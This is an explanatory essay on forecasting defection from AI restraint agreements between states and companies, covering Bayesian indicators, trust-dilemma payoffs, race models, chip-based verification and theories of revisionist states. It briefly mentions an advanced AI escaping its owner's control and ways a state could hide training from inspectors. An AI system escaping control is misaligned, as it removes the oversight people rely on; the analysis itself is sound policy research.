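# Predicting which AI developers or states would defect in a race or deployment contest

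## What counts as defection and how an indicator works

Governments and AI companies sometimes agree to slow down, to test a system before releasing it, or to withhold it. Such restraint is safe for each member only if the others keep to it, so each has to forecast what the others will do. Defection means breaking, evading, leaving or exploiting an arrangement of mutual restraint to gain an advantage. To predict it, forecasters use indicators, which are observable facts that are either more common or less common among future defectors than among future cooperators.

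Suppose two rival powers, A and B, are each close to building an AI system far more capable than anything in use. They have agreed that neither will deploy its system until it passes tests that both accept. A's government then learns that B could be ready within two years. It has to decide whether to keep waiting, and that depends on whether it expects B to wait too.

In 2022, Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described what he called the "rival AI deployment problem". An actor has strong evidence, with a probability above 75%, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears for its own values or interests. It can acquiesce, which avoids conflict but leaves the rival free to skimp on safety or lock in its own values. It can seek an agreement before deployment on what tests a system must pass and how its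 owner may use it. Or it can threaten coercion, such as sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, which risks unintended escalation. Belfield thought an agreement might be the least bad option and called for more research into how the parties could monitor and verify it.

A's forecast affects all three options. If A overestimates the chance that B will cheat, it may threaten B when B would have kept its word, and the threat may drive B out of the agreement. If A underestimates that chance, it waits while B deploys.

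### The forms defection can take

B might leave openly, as the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran under the first Trump administration. Observers can often see this coming, because withdrawal usually takes a public decision, which politicians tend to argue about beforehand. But the warning may be too short to be useful. If B's system is ready on the day B withdraws, A learns of the exit and the deployment together.

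B might instead stay in and cheat. B would hide the violation, so to see it coming A has to look for insiders willing to talk and for signs of preparation, such as chip purchases, construction, heat and power use at data centres, and specialists changing jobs. States have a mixed record at this and have erred in both directions. The United States was surprised by how soon the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb, then in the late 1950s credited it with missiles it did not have. Western intelligence also failed to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s, which came to light through whistleblowers such as Ken Alibek. An AI project may be even harder to find, since a forbidden training run can share a data centre with many permitted ones.

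More subtly, B could comply with every clause and still defeat the agreement's purpose. Suppose the agreement forbids either side to "deploy" an untested system. On a broad reading, a state deploys a system whenever it uses it in a way that affects the world, which includes acting on the recommendations of a system that never leaves a closed facility. On a narrow reading, only public release counts, so B's ministries could run their economic and military planning on the untested system for months without breaching the agreement. A can find such gaps by reading the text before it signs, but that doesn't tell A whether B intends to use them. The gaps also depend on what the agreement prohibits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI capability altogether.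 Under a rule like that, a training run can be a violation, whereas a rule that covers only deployment would let B train any system.

Finally, B might comply in full while the agreement lasts, then exploit an advantage it gained in the meantime. While it waits, B buys chips, hires researchers and improves its methods, none of which the agreement forbids. When the agreement lapses, or when B's system passes the tests first, B uses its lead to dictate terms. In the extreme case the lead is a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for B to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the powers make no deals in advance about the world after advanced AI. One of them pulls ahead, it is then too late to negotiate, and the losers end up with nothing. An agreement that covers only the period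 before deployment leaves its members exposed to much the same outcome. A can count B's chips and researchers but can't see how B plans to use them. B's record of compliance is little help, because a patient exploiter would have the same record as an honest partner.

A forecast must therefore specify the form of defection and the period it covers. A hostile speech in B's parliament may be good evidence of a coming exit but almost no evidence of a secret programme, because the people running such a programme have a strong reason to keep the speeches friendly.

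Whether a breach counts as defection also depends on its purpose. If an engineer at B misconfigures a server and an untested system reaches the public, B has breached the agreement without defecting from it. If B leaves because it has found A cheating, A is the defector. In practice, if B does defect, it will claim one of these excuses, and A may have to act before it can check the claim.

### States, companies and the government behind a company

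So far A and B have been states. Belfield acknowledged in 2022 that governments were not major players in cutting-edge AI research. He compared this with cyberattacks, where private companies and criminal groups do much of the development but major governments direct the biggest operations, such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. He thought AI might follow the same pattern.

A court or regulator may be able to hold a company to an agreement, but a state can change its own law, and no higher authority can compel it to comply. Yet a company does not fully control its own conduct. Its managers may sincerely intend to hold a system back, and their government may then order them to hand it over. A forecast about a company therefore has to cover both what its managers would choose and what their government might make them do.

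Suppose a company has a 10% chance of choosing to break an agreement, and its government has a 20% chance of ordering it to do so. If the two are independent, the company has a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) of keeping the agreement and a 28% chance of breaking it. An observer who studied only the company's managers would estimate the chance of a breach at 10%.

A state's compliance also depends on its companies. A government that signs an agreement promises that companies it may not watch closely will behave a certain way, and one of them could break the agreement without the government's knowledge. When oversight is that weak, even good evidence about a head of state's intentions is a poor basis for predicting what the companies will do.

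### Type and situation

An actor may defect because of its type or its situation. Its type is its hidden preferences, here whether it would exploit the restraint of others if it could. Its situation is the pressures any actor in its place would face: how much it would gain by moving first, how much it would lose if a rival moved first, and how well it can see what the rival is doing.

The political scientist Robert Jervis did much to distinguish states that fight out of greed from states that fight out of fear. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a profile of his work, credits him with keeping sight of "greedy aggressors" while stressing a more surprising source of conflict, states that mainly want security and fight anyway. They fight because of the security dilemma, in which whatever one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. One side arms out of fear, the other arms in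 response, and two states that were content with the status quo end up in an arms race. Snyder explains that Jervis thought this happens when attack has the advantage over defence, not wherever states lack a common government. Where defence is easier or cheaper, and above all where each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, both can become safer at once.

The AI version is a trust dilemma: each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. How much confidence each side needs before restraint makes sense depends on the payoffs, the subject of the next section. For a forecast, the important consequence is that a well-meaning actor can defect and an ill-meaning one can comply. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence services judge their adversaries, has a category for the latter. Alongside expansionist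 states and those that want only to keep their relative position, she lists opportunistic ones, which would like a change in the distribution of power but do not pursue it when the cost looks high. Observed in an expensive year, an opportunist passes for a contented state. (How scholars sort states into status quo and revisionist powers is a large subject of its own.)

Some invented numbers show why neither half will do alone. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is an exploiter and an 80% chance that it mainly wants to be safe. With intrusive inspections and little to gain from moving first, an exploiter might defect 30% of the time and a security-seeker 2%. The overall chance of defection is

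0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076, or about 8%.

Now take away the inspections and let B fear that A is about to deploy. An exploiter might defect 90% of the time and a security-seeker 40%:

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.50, or 50%.

B's type has not changed, but the chance that it defects has risen more than sixfold, to 0.50. Nearly two thirds of that (0.32) comes from the possibility that B is a frightened actor that would have preferred the agreement to hold. If B defects under these conditions, A should raise its estimate that B is an exploiter only from 20% to 36%.

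People tend to make this inference badly. Snyder's list of the biases that Jervis examined includes a tendency to overestimate how far opponents intend the harm they cause, and to underestimate how far they are responding to one's own actions. A government with this tendency will attribute B's new data centre to ambition when B built it in response to A's.

*An Interview with Robert Jervis* (Jervis and Gavin, 2019) illustrates how much can depend on the judgement of an actor's type. In about 1964 Jervis heard two theorists of conflict, Thomas Schelling and Anatol Rapoport, speak at a conference on deterrence in Berkeley. He concluded that they disagreed about the Soviet Union, and about what conciliation or threats would do in that case, rather than about general theories of the world. If he was right, better evidence about the Soviet Union might have settled their disagreement, but a better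 theory of deterrence would not have.

### Signals and indices

Jervis also supplied the standard distinction between kinds of evidence, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals, in his sense, are what an actor puts out in order to create an impression, and it can put them out cheaply whether or not the impression is true. A promise to respect the tests is a signal, and so is a warm communiqué. Indices are evidence that the observer takes to be beyond the actor's power to fake, because, as Snyder puts it, they are too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up. Snyder equates the pair with what later scholars call cheap talk and costly signals. The fit is loose, though, since an index need not be a message at all. B's electricity consumption may give B away without B ever having meant to communicate anything. (Costly signals, acts whose price a would-be defector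 would not pay, need separate treatment.)

What an observer can learn from an index depends on their theory of what it indicates. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that leaders start conflicts abroad to distract their citizens will treat social unrest in a rival state as an index of coming aggression. The official will also consider it fairly trustworthy, because a government is unlikely to stage riots against itself to create a false image. The same riots will tell an official who rejects that theory nothing about foreign policy.

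Indices can also become less reliable as people learn to manipulate them. Jervis studied this manipulation as well as the use of indices, and AI offers many opportunities for it. Suppose A watches for very large data centres because it believes nobody can train a frontier system without one. Once B knows this, it has a reason to spread the work over several smaller sites, or to place it inside a commercial cloud business with many other customers. A can then infer less about B's plans from the size of B's largest data centre.

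### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these ideas a measure. It is easiest to use with odds. Let D stand for "B will defect", C for "B will cooperate" and E for an indicator that A has observed. Then

P(D | E) / P(C | E) = [P(D) / P(C)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | C)].

The left side is the odds of defection after the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior odds, A's view before the evidence. The last term is the likelihood ratio, how many times as often the indicator appears among defectors as among cooperators.

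Suppose A starts with a prior of 20% that B will defect, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A then observes an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 3. The new odds are 0.75, and the new probability is 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. Counting actors gives the same result. Of 100 actors in B's position, 20 will defect and 80 will not. If the indicator appears in 60% of defectors and 20% of cooperators, 12 defectors and 16 cooperators will show it, and 12 out of 28 is 43%. Even though the indicator is fairly informative, most of the actors that show it will still cooperate. The absence of the indicator is also evidence, because it leaves 8 defectors and 64 cooperators, which lowers the probability of defection to 11%.

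A worthless indicator has a likelihood ratio of 1. Yarhi-Milo sets out the usual reasoning about cheap talk similarly: actors with benign and malign intentions could equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice, so the action gives no credible information about their plans. Manipulation pushes the ratio towards 1. If half of the defectors who would have shown the indicator above learn to conceal it, it appears in 30% of defectors instead of 60%. The ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and seeing the indicator raises the estimated probability that A will defect only from 20% to 27%.

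If several indicators are independent, A can multiply their ratios. Three indicators with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 6.75 and the probability to about 87%, which is probably high enough for A to act on.

But suppose the three indicators are a jump in B's AI budget, a large order for chips and a new data centre, all produced by one decision to expand the programme. Once A knows about the budget, it should expect the chip order and the data centre whether B is a defector or a cooperator, so they add no evidence. The correct multiplier is 3, applied once, which gives a probability of 43%. Applying it for each indicator would count the same decision three times and double the estimated probability of defection.

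Most real cases lie in between. For these, the forecaster estimates how much more common each new indicator is among defectors than among cooperators, *given the indicators already counted*. If the chip order has a ratio of 1.5 once A knows the budget, and the data centre has a ratio of 1.2 once A knows both, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4 and the probability is 57%. Nobody has a record of past AI agreements from which to count such frequencies, so the ratios are judgements and the results are less precise than the decimals suggest. The arithmetic is still worth doing, because the forecaster has to state which indicators overlap.

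The prior can also be counted twice. Two observers may reasonably start from different priors, but if they agree on how often defectors and cooperators show an indicator, seeing it should multiply both observers' odds of defection by the same factor. Yarhi-Milo argues that decision-makers with hawkish views of an adversary tend to read even a costly conciliatory act as a trick or a product of domestic politics, so their suspicion sets the prior and then cancels the evidence against it. Her account also covers the habits of intelligence agencies. She tested it on British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It fitted the record better than theories that observers rely on costly actions or military capabilities. She did not assess whether the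 observers had judged their adversaries correctly.

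## Incentives that push any actor to defect

B's situation is easier to study than its type, because A can estimate what B stands to gain or lose before knowing much about B's character. Game theorists represent these gains and losses with four numbers.

### Four payoffs and a threshold

Two sides, A and B, can each hold back or race. B receives T (the temptation payoff) if it races while A holds back, R (the reward) if both hold back, P (the punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it holds back while A races. The payoffs cover everything B cares about, including the risk of an accident that would harm both sides.

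In a prisoner's dilemma, an actor does best by racing while the other holds back. Its next best outcome is that both hold back, followed by both racing, and its worst is holding back while the other races. Each actor therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both held back. In a trust dilemma, an actor does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races.

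What B does in a trust dilemma depends on its confidence in A. If p is the probability that B gives to A's restraint, holding back is worth pR + (1 − p)S to B, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

and solving for p gives the lowest confidence at which B will restrain itself:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, p* is 2/3. B prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it will race if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A will. In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so no value of p satisfies the inequality, and reassuring B about A's intentions makes no difference.

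To predict what B will do, A therefore has to estimate what B believes about A. A has some control over that belief but none over B's type.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply the same expected-value comparison to AI companies. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the study of social effects, and they identify five factors that favour it. One is high trust, which means a high p. The other four change the payoffs, and therefore how much trust a company needs to cooperate. They give only the direction of each effect, but the example above can show its size.

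| Factor | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0 | 67% |
| Shared upside | R rises to 6 | 40% |
| Low exposure | S rises to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | T falls to 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | P falls to 1 | 50% |

Exposure and advantage both depend on how much being first matters, and Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that it may matter less than people assume. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes with customers and regulators. A company that could catch up easily loses little by waiting, so it needs less trust in its rivals than a company that would lose its market permanently.

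### Whether AI is a trust dilemma

Researchers disagree about whether T or R is larger for the most advanced AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that R is larger, based on two premises that advocates of an American race already accept. The first is that superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival.

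If so, a rival that sees such a project nearing completion has reason to attack it, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its owner if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability that the military advantage requires would leave little time to develop controls. The few people in command of the system could also use it to overturn their own country's constitution. A state faces all three dangers whether it races alone or against a rival, so they lower T as well as P.

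Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being exploited. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would not be a trust dilemma.) The threshold formula then gives

p* = (1 − 0) / ((10 − 2) + (1 − 0)) = 1/9, or about 11%.

A state with these payoffs would hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race. The paper concludes from this gap between the good and the bad equilibrium that verification could sustain an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

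But another example in the same paper gives a much higher threshold. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%, which means it needs at least 90% confidence in China's restraint. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that a state may knowingly accept a risk to all humanity for its own survival. Their conclusion also depends heavily on the numbers, since the threshold is 11% if racing alone is nearly as bad as racing together, and 90% if racing alone is fairly safe and losing is fatal.

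Some commentators think that losing an AI race is fatal and that winning it is worth a great deal. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this view, and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Hunter Ash as its advocates. One quoted passage reads, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button". On this account, AI lacks the threat of retaliation that stabilised nuclear rivalry, because the loser cannot build its own system once the winner has used one. According to the same passage, any treaty would also be nearly impossible to enforce.

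The critics could be right that states would race even if T does not exceed R. If R, T and P stay at 4, 3 and 2 but S drops to −10, the game is still a trust dilemma, and cooperating is the better choice only for a government that is more than about 92% sure its rival will cooperate too. Few governments have that much confidence in a rival, so most would race.

Another difficulty is that people within a state have different payoffs. Mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries while a lone victory is best for the officials who decide. Katzke and Futerman's third danger, a concentration of power at home, is open to this objection. It threatens the public, but the person who expects to hold that power may see it as a benefit of winning.

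Others have since argued that self-interest favours restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a formal model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns the United States that it could lose the race, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or see the system escape human control. But a list of dangers does not settle which game the states are in, because that depends on how the dangers compare with the value of winning.

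### The payoff for defecting first

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, attempt this comparison. Their subject is agreements that rely on tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, which could prove to outsiders how an owner has used the chips or block forbidden uses. In an appendix they ask when a state would secretly break such an agreement. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and use three other quantities:

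- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins the race.

Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. The agreement is stable if the first defector's expected payoff is below the value of restraint:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

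For U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection could keep it below that limit, but they warn that the result is sensitive to U(W). A state that mainly wants to keep what it has would put U(W) near 1, whereas one that values territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might put it between 2 and 10. At U(W) = 2, the limit drops to 56%, barely above the 50% chance that a defector with no head start would have. Raising P(doom) to 33% would bring the limit back to about 75%.

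If the risk is high enough, defection does not pay even for a state that is certain to win. The inequality puts this point at P(doom) = 1 − 1/U(W), or 33% when U(W) is 1.5. (The appendix prints the cutoff as 1/U(W), which does not follow from its own inequality and would give 67%.)

Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI systems. This makes defection more attractive, because a failed attempt is less bad for the state. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on the first defector's chance of winning falls from 74% to 68%.

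The stability condition also assumes that B is sure of A's restraint. If B is not sure, and each side has an even chance of winning when both defect at once, the model supplies all four payoffs and the formula for p* applies. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 10%, a first defector with a 60% chance of winning gets T = 0.81, the other side gets S = 0.54, and mutual racing gives each P = 0.675. B then needs to be at least 42% confident that A will hold back before holding back itself is worthwhile. If slower detection raises the first defector's chance of winning to 70%, that threshold rises to 83%. The agreement passes Aarne and Petrie's test in both cases, but in the second a modest doubt about A's restraint is enough to break it.

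The model also bears on who will join an agreement. A state far ahead is likely to win without one. If its chance of winning is 80% and U(W) is still 1.5, it would prefer to stay out unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. The laggard could offer concessions to make joining more valuable to the leader, and a leader that refuses generous concessions gives evidence of how it values winning.

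### Detection time in a repeated contest

Even if T exceeds R, B can still hold back because it expects to deal with A again. Suppose A and B face the same prisoner's dilemma in every period, and each holds back until it finds the other cheating, after which it races for good. B values a payoff one period from now at δ times the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1. If B cheats, it gets T in each of the k periods before A finds out and responds, and P in every period after that.

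Perpetual restraint is worth R/(1 − δ) to B. Cheating is worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 2, the right side is 1/3. B needs a δ of only 0.33 if A responds after one period, but 0.58 if A takes two periods, 0.69 if A takes three and 0.83 if A takes six. The delay lasts until A responds, so an inspector who finds a violation in a week achieves little if the governments then argue for five months about what it means.

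These requirements look mild for a state. Even if A took ten years to respond, B would keep the agreement as long as it valued next year's payoff at about 90% of this year's. But δ also reflects the chance that there will be a next period, and in AI that may be the larger worry. Suppose B values future payoffs as much as present ones but sees a 10% chance each month that someone's breakthrough will end the contest. Its monthly δ is then 0.9, and it will keep the agreement only if A would respond within ten months. If the monthly chance is 20%, A must respond within four months. Even a patient actor has little reason to care about its later reputation if it expects the decisive system soon.

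Askell and colleagues make a related point about companies. If AI advances in a sudden jump, responsible development becomes more like a game played only once, and the incentive to cooperate weakens. If companies instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, their future dealings still give them a reason to cooperate, though a company with a close rival still gains from moving faster.

How an agreement is enforced also affects detection. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only verify what members do with agreements in which chips block violations. Verification can expose a cheater quickly, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning near 50%. But if the agreement then collapses, both sides can race with large stocks of unrestricted chips. Chips that block violations make cheating harder, but a state that gets around the restriction may gain a long lead over rivals whose chips are still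 restricted.

### How far racers cut safety

So far each actor has had two choices, but in practice a developer can also cut safety a little at a time. Several research teams have modelled how far competition would push developers to do so.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

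Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Adding teams usually increases it, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

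Less intuitively, disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and knowing about rivals can make it more likely. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a strong team that does not know its rivals' capabilities assumes it is probably ahead and can be careful.

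Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this last result depends on the assumption that the best team always wins. In their model, luck also affects who wins, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how steeply a state's chance of winning rises with its lead in performance. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30. In their worked example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. As luck matters more, two closely matched states that know each other's capabilities gain less from cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful.

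Races also tend to become more dangerous as m rises. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that m is low while nobody knows which approach will work and high once a technology is an improved version of an existing one. They see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, as success began to look closer, American scientists started concealing their results and pressing on without checking necessary calculations. In AI, being able to predict how much a given amount of extra computing power will improve a system would be a sign of high m. Developers have more reason to defect when they are racing with reliable methods than when any of them might succeed by luck.

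None of this implies that verification is harmful, because "information" in these models means knowledge of how capable a rival is, whereas an agreement requires knowledge of whether the rival is complying. But inspections tend to reveal both. Coe and Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that arms control is rare largely because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because its development would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be integrated into the economy. They acknowledge that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

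### Reading the incentives from outside

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much hope of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks deploying an unsafe system, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is behind near the end of a race but could still win by cutting a corner.

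The other race models predict the opposite for a closely matched pair. When capabilities are public and luck matters little, a leader cuts safety most if a rival is just behind it. In those models the states choose their safety level once, whereas in the model by Stafford and his co-authors they can wait and learn. Letting them wait seems closer to AI development, where a company can postpone a release for months, but neither assumption is obviously right. A forecaster therefore cannot give the US–China gap a fixed likelihood ratio, because a narrowing gap might make China less desperate and the United States more so.

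Estimates of that gap have also been poor. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less on it than American companies spent on their leading models. The episode is too old to show how far apart the two countries are now, but it suggests that A should work with a range of gaps and check whether its forecast reverses within that range.

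The gap between leader and laggard also affects what kind of agreement can last. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of supremacy are high, the size of the gap determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

**Compute build-out.** Chips, data centres and power supplies are better evidence of how quickly B could race than of whether it has chosen to. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer that it is racing to build superintelligence, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. The opposite error is to see no unusual construction and conclude that B is not racing, when a new algorithm or model design has made the construction unnecessary. A large data centre by itself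 therefore deserves a likelihood ratio not far above 1. It is stronger evidence if B has kept it off a register that the agreement requires.

A cares about how long B would need to finish. Emery-Xu et al. cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a state completes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. A can use the same estimate to judge how soon B could benefit from leaving an agreement.

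A can estimate the **detection time** from the agreement's terms on what inspectors may visit, how often they visit and who has to agree before the members respond. A can also calculate some of the odds of detection. Aarne and Petrie consider testing one finished chip in every thousand at random, which would give a batch of 1,000 tampered chips a 63% chance of being caught at that stage. By the same formula, a batch of 100 would have only about a 10% chance. The method therefore protects much better against a large secret training project than against the theft of a finished model, which might take a single compromised chip.

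A high chance of catching violations does little to deter defection unless they are caught quickly relative to the pace of AI progress. AI Frontiers makes this objection to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which states would deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The threat works only if a rival can detect the bid in time. If a laboratory can make and use a breakthrough within weeks, a monitoring system that needs months barely reduces the incentive to move first. More spying may not solve the problem, since agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal secrets that speed up their own side's work.

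**Beliefs about risk.** Aarne and Petrie base their 10% figure for catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They adjust the survey figure upwards because the questions were not specifically about a world without international coordination. With U(W) at 1.5, moving from 5% to 10% raises the chance of victory a state needs before defecting first is worthwhile only from 70% to 74%, so beliefs in this range do little to deter a state that expects to win.

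The researchers' beliefs are also only a proxy for those of the people who decide. A can look instead at what B's leaders do when caution would slow them down, such as whether they delay a system after a bad test result. Even progress on safety is an ambiguous sign, because if B's engineers make its system somewhat safer, A may have more reason to expect B to deploy it early. In an example from Stafford and colleagues with enmity at 0.3, the states can hold back from full deployment while one is behind the other if each full deployment carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can build.

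## How scholars define and recognise revisionist states

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state's temptation to defect first depends heavily on how much it values winning. Scholars of international relations classify states by a similar difference in attitude. Status quo powers are broadly content with the existing rules and distribution of power, while revisionist powers want to change one or both. A state that could tell whether its rival was revisionist would learn something about the rival's type that it could not learn by counting the rival's AI chips. Scholars have tried to distinguish the two kinds of power since the 1930s, and they still disagree about what revisionists want.

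### From Versailles to wolves and jackals

According to The Conversation, the word "revisionist" originally described countries that opposed the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War. The British historian E. H. Carr thought these countries profited least from the existing order. Rynning and Ringsmose (2008), in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?*, quote his argument that those who profit most from an order can sustain it only by making enough concessions for the others to tolerate it. Carr thought the defenders of an order were as responsible for orderly change as its challengers. In his account, revisionists want a better share of the benefits and might be satisfied if they get it. Critics later faulted Carr for failing to condemn Hitler in the 1930s, and Hitler is the standard example of a revisionist whom concessions did not satisfy.

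Hans Morgenthau saw revisionist states as those that want to overturn the balance of power, whatever their initial grievance. He also believed that all states desire power, and critics objected that he therefore could not explain why only some of them try to upset the balance.

Arnold Wolfers gave the classical definition of a revisionist state in 1962. *Whose Revisionism, Which International Order?* (Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont, 2023) summarises it as a state that wants to change the established order, is ready to use force to do so, and seeks superiority over its opponents rather than a balance with them. Wolfers thought that an order seldom changes much without the threat of overwhelming force, so a state that wants new rules first needs superior power.

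A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, published in 1958, linked revisionism to the timing of wars. He argued that the greatest wars happen when a rising power that is dissatisfied with the existing order catches up with the leading power. If the rising power is satisfied, the order survives the change in rank. Organski's revisionist typically wants higher status or different rules, and becomes dangerous once it is strong enough to demand them.

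Many later realists dropped the distinction. Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz assumed that states seek security and behave like satisfied powers, so they blamed expansion on problems inside the expanding state, such as narrow interest groups taking over its political system. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer assumed that the lack of a world government pushes nearly every state to seek more power. Mearsheimer cited a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980 in which the side that started the war won 39, or about 62%.

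If every state is revisionist, or none is, the label doesn't help a forecaster predict which states will defect. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so A should study only B's situation.

Randall Schweller revived the distinction between status quo and revisionist states in the 1990s, objecting that defensive realists had imagined "a world of all cops and no robbers". He placed states on a single scale according to how much they would sacrifice to change the status quo or to defend it. He divided the states that want change into wolves and jackals. Wolves expand recklessly because they do not fear loss, and his examples range from Alexander the Great to Hitler. Jackals also want to expand by force, but they wait for a wolf to attack and then join in for a share of the gains.

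In an AI agreement with many members, a jackal would comply until another member defected, then soon defect too. Inspectors would find no violation by the jackal before then, so A could easily underestimate how many members would follow one defector.

### Johnston's five tests

Schweller's scale gives A no way to work out where B falls on it. Johnston (2003), in *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, proposed a set of indicators for doing this and applied them to China, in response to a growing number of commentators who thought the country was becoming a greater source of instability. The indicators are whether a state joins international institutions, complies with their rules, tries to change those rules, prefers a redistribution of power, and acts to bring one about.

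The tests of joining, complying and rewriting concern the rules, while the other two concern power. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, credit Johnston with separating the two. He looked at how actively a state challenges rules that most other states support most of the time, and at how it regards and responds to a distribution of power that puts it at a disadvantage.

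China's record up to 2003 shows how each test works and where it can mislead.

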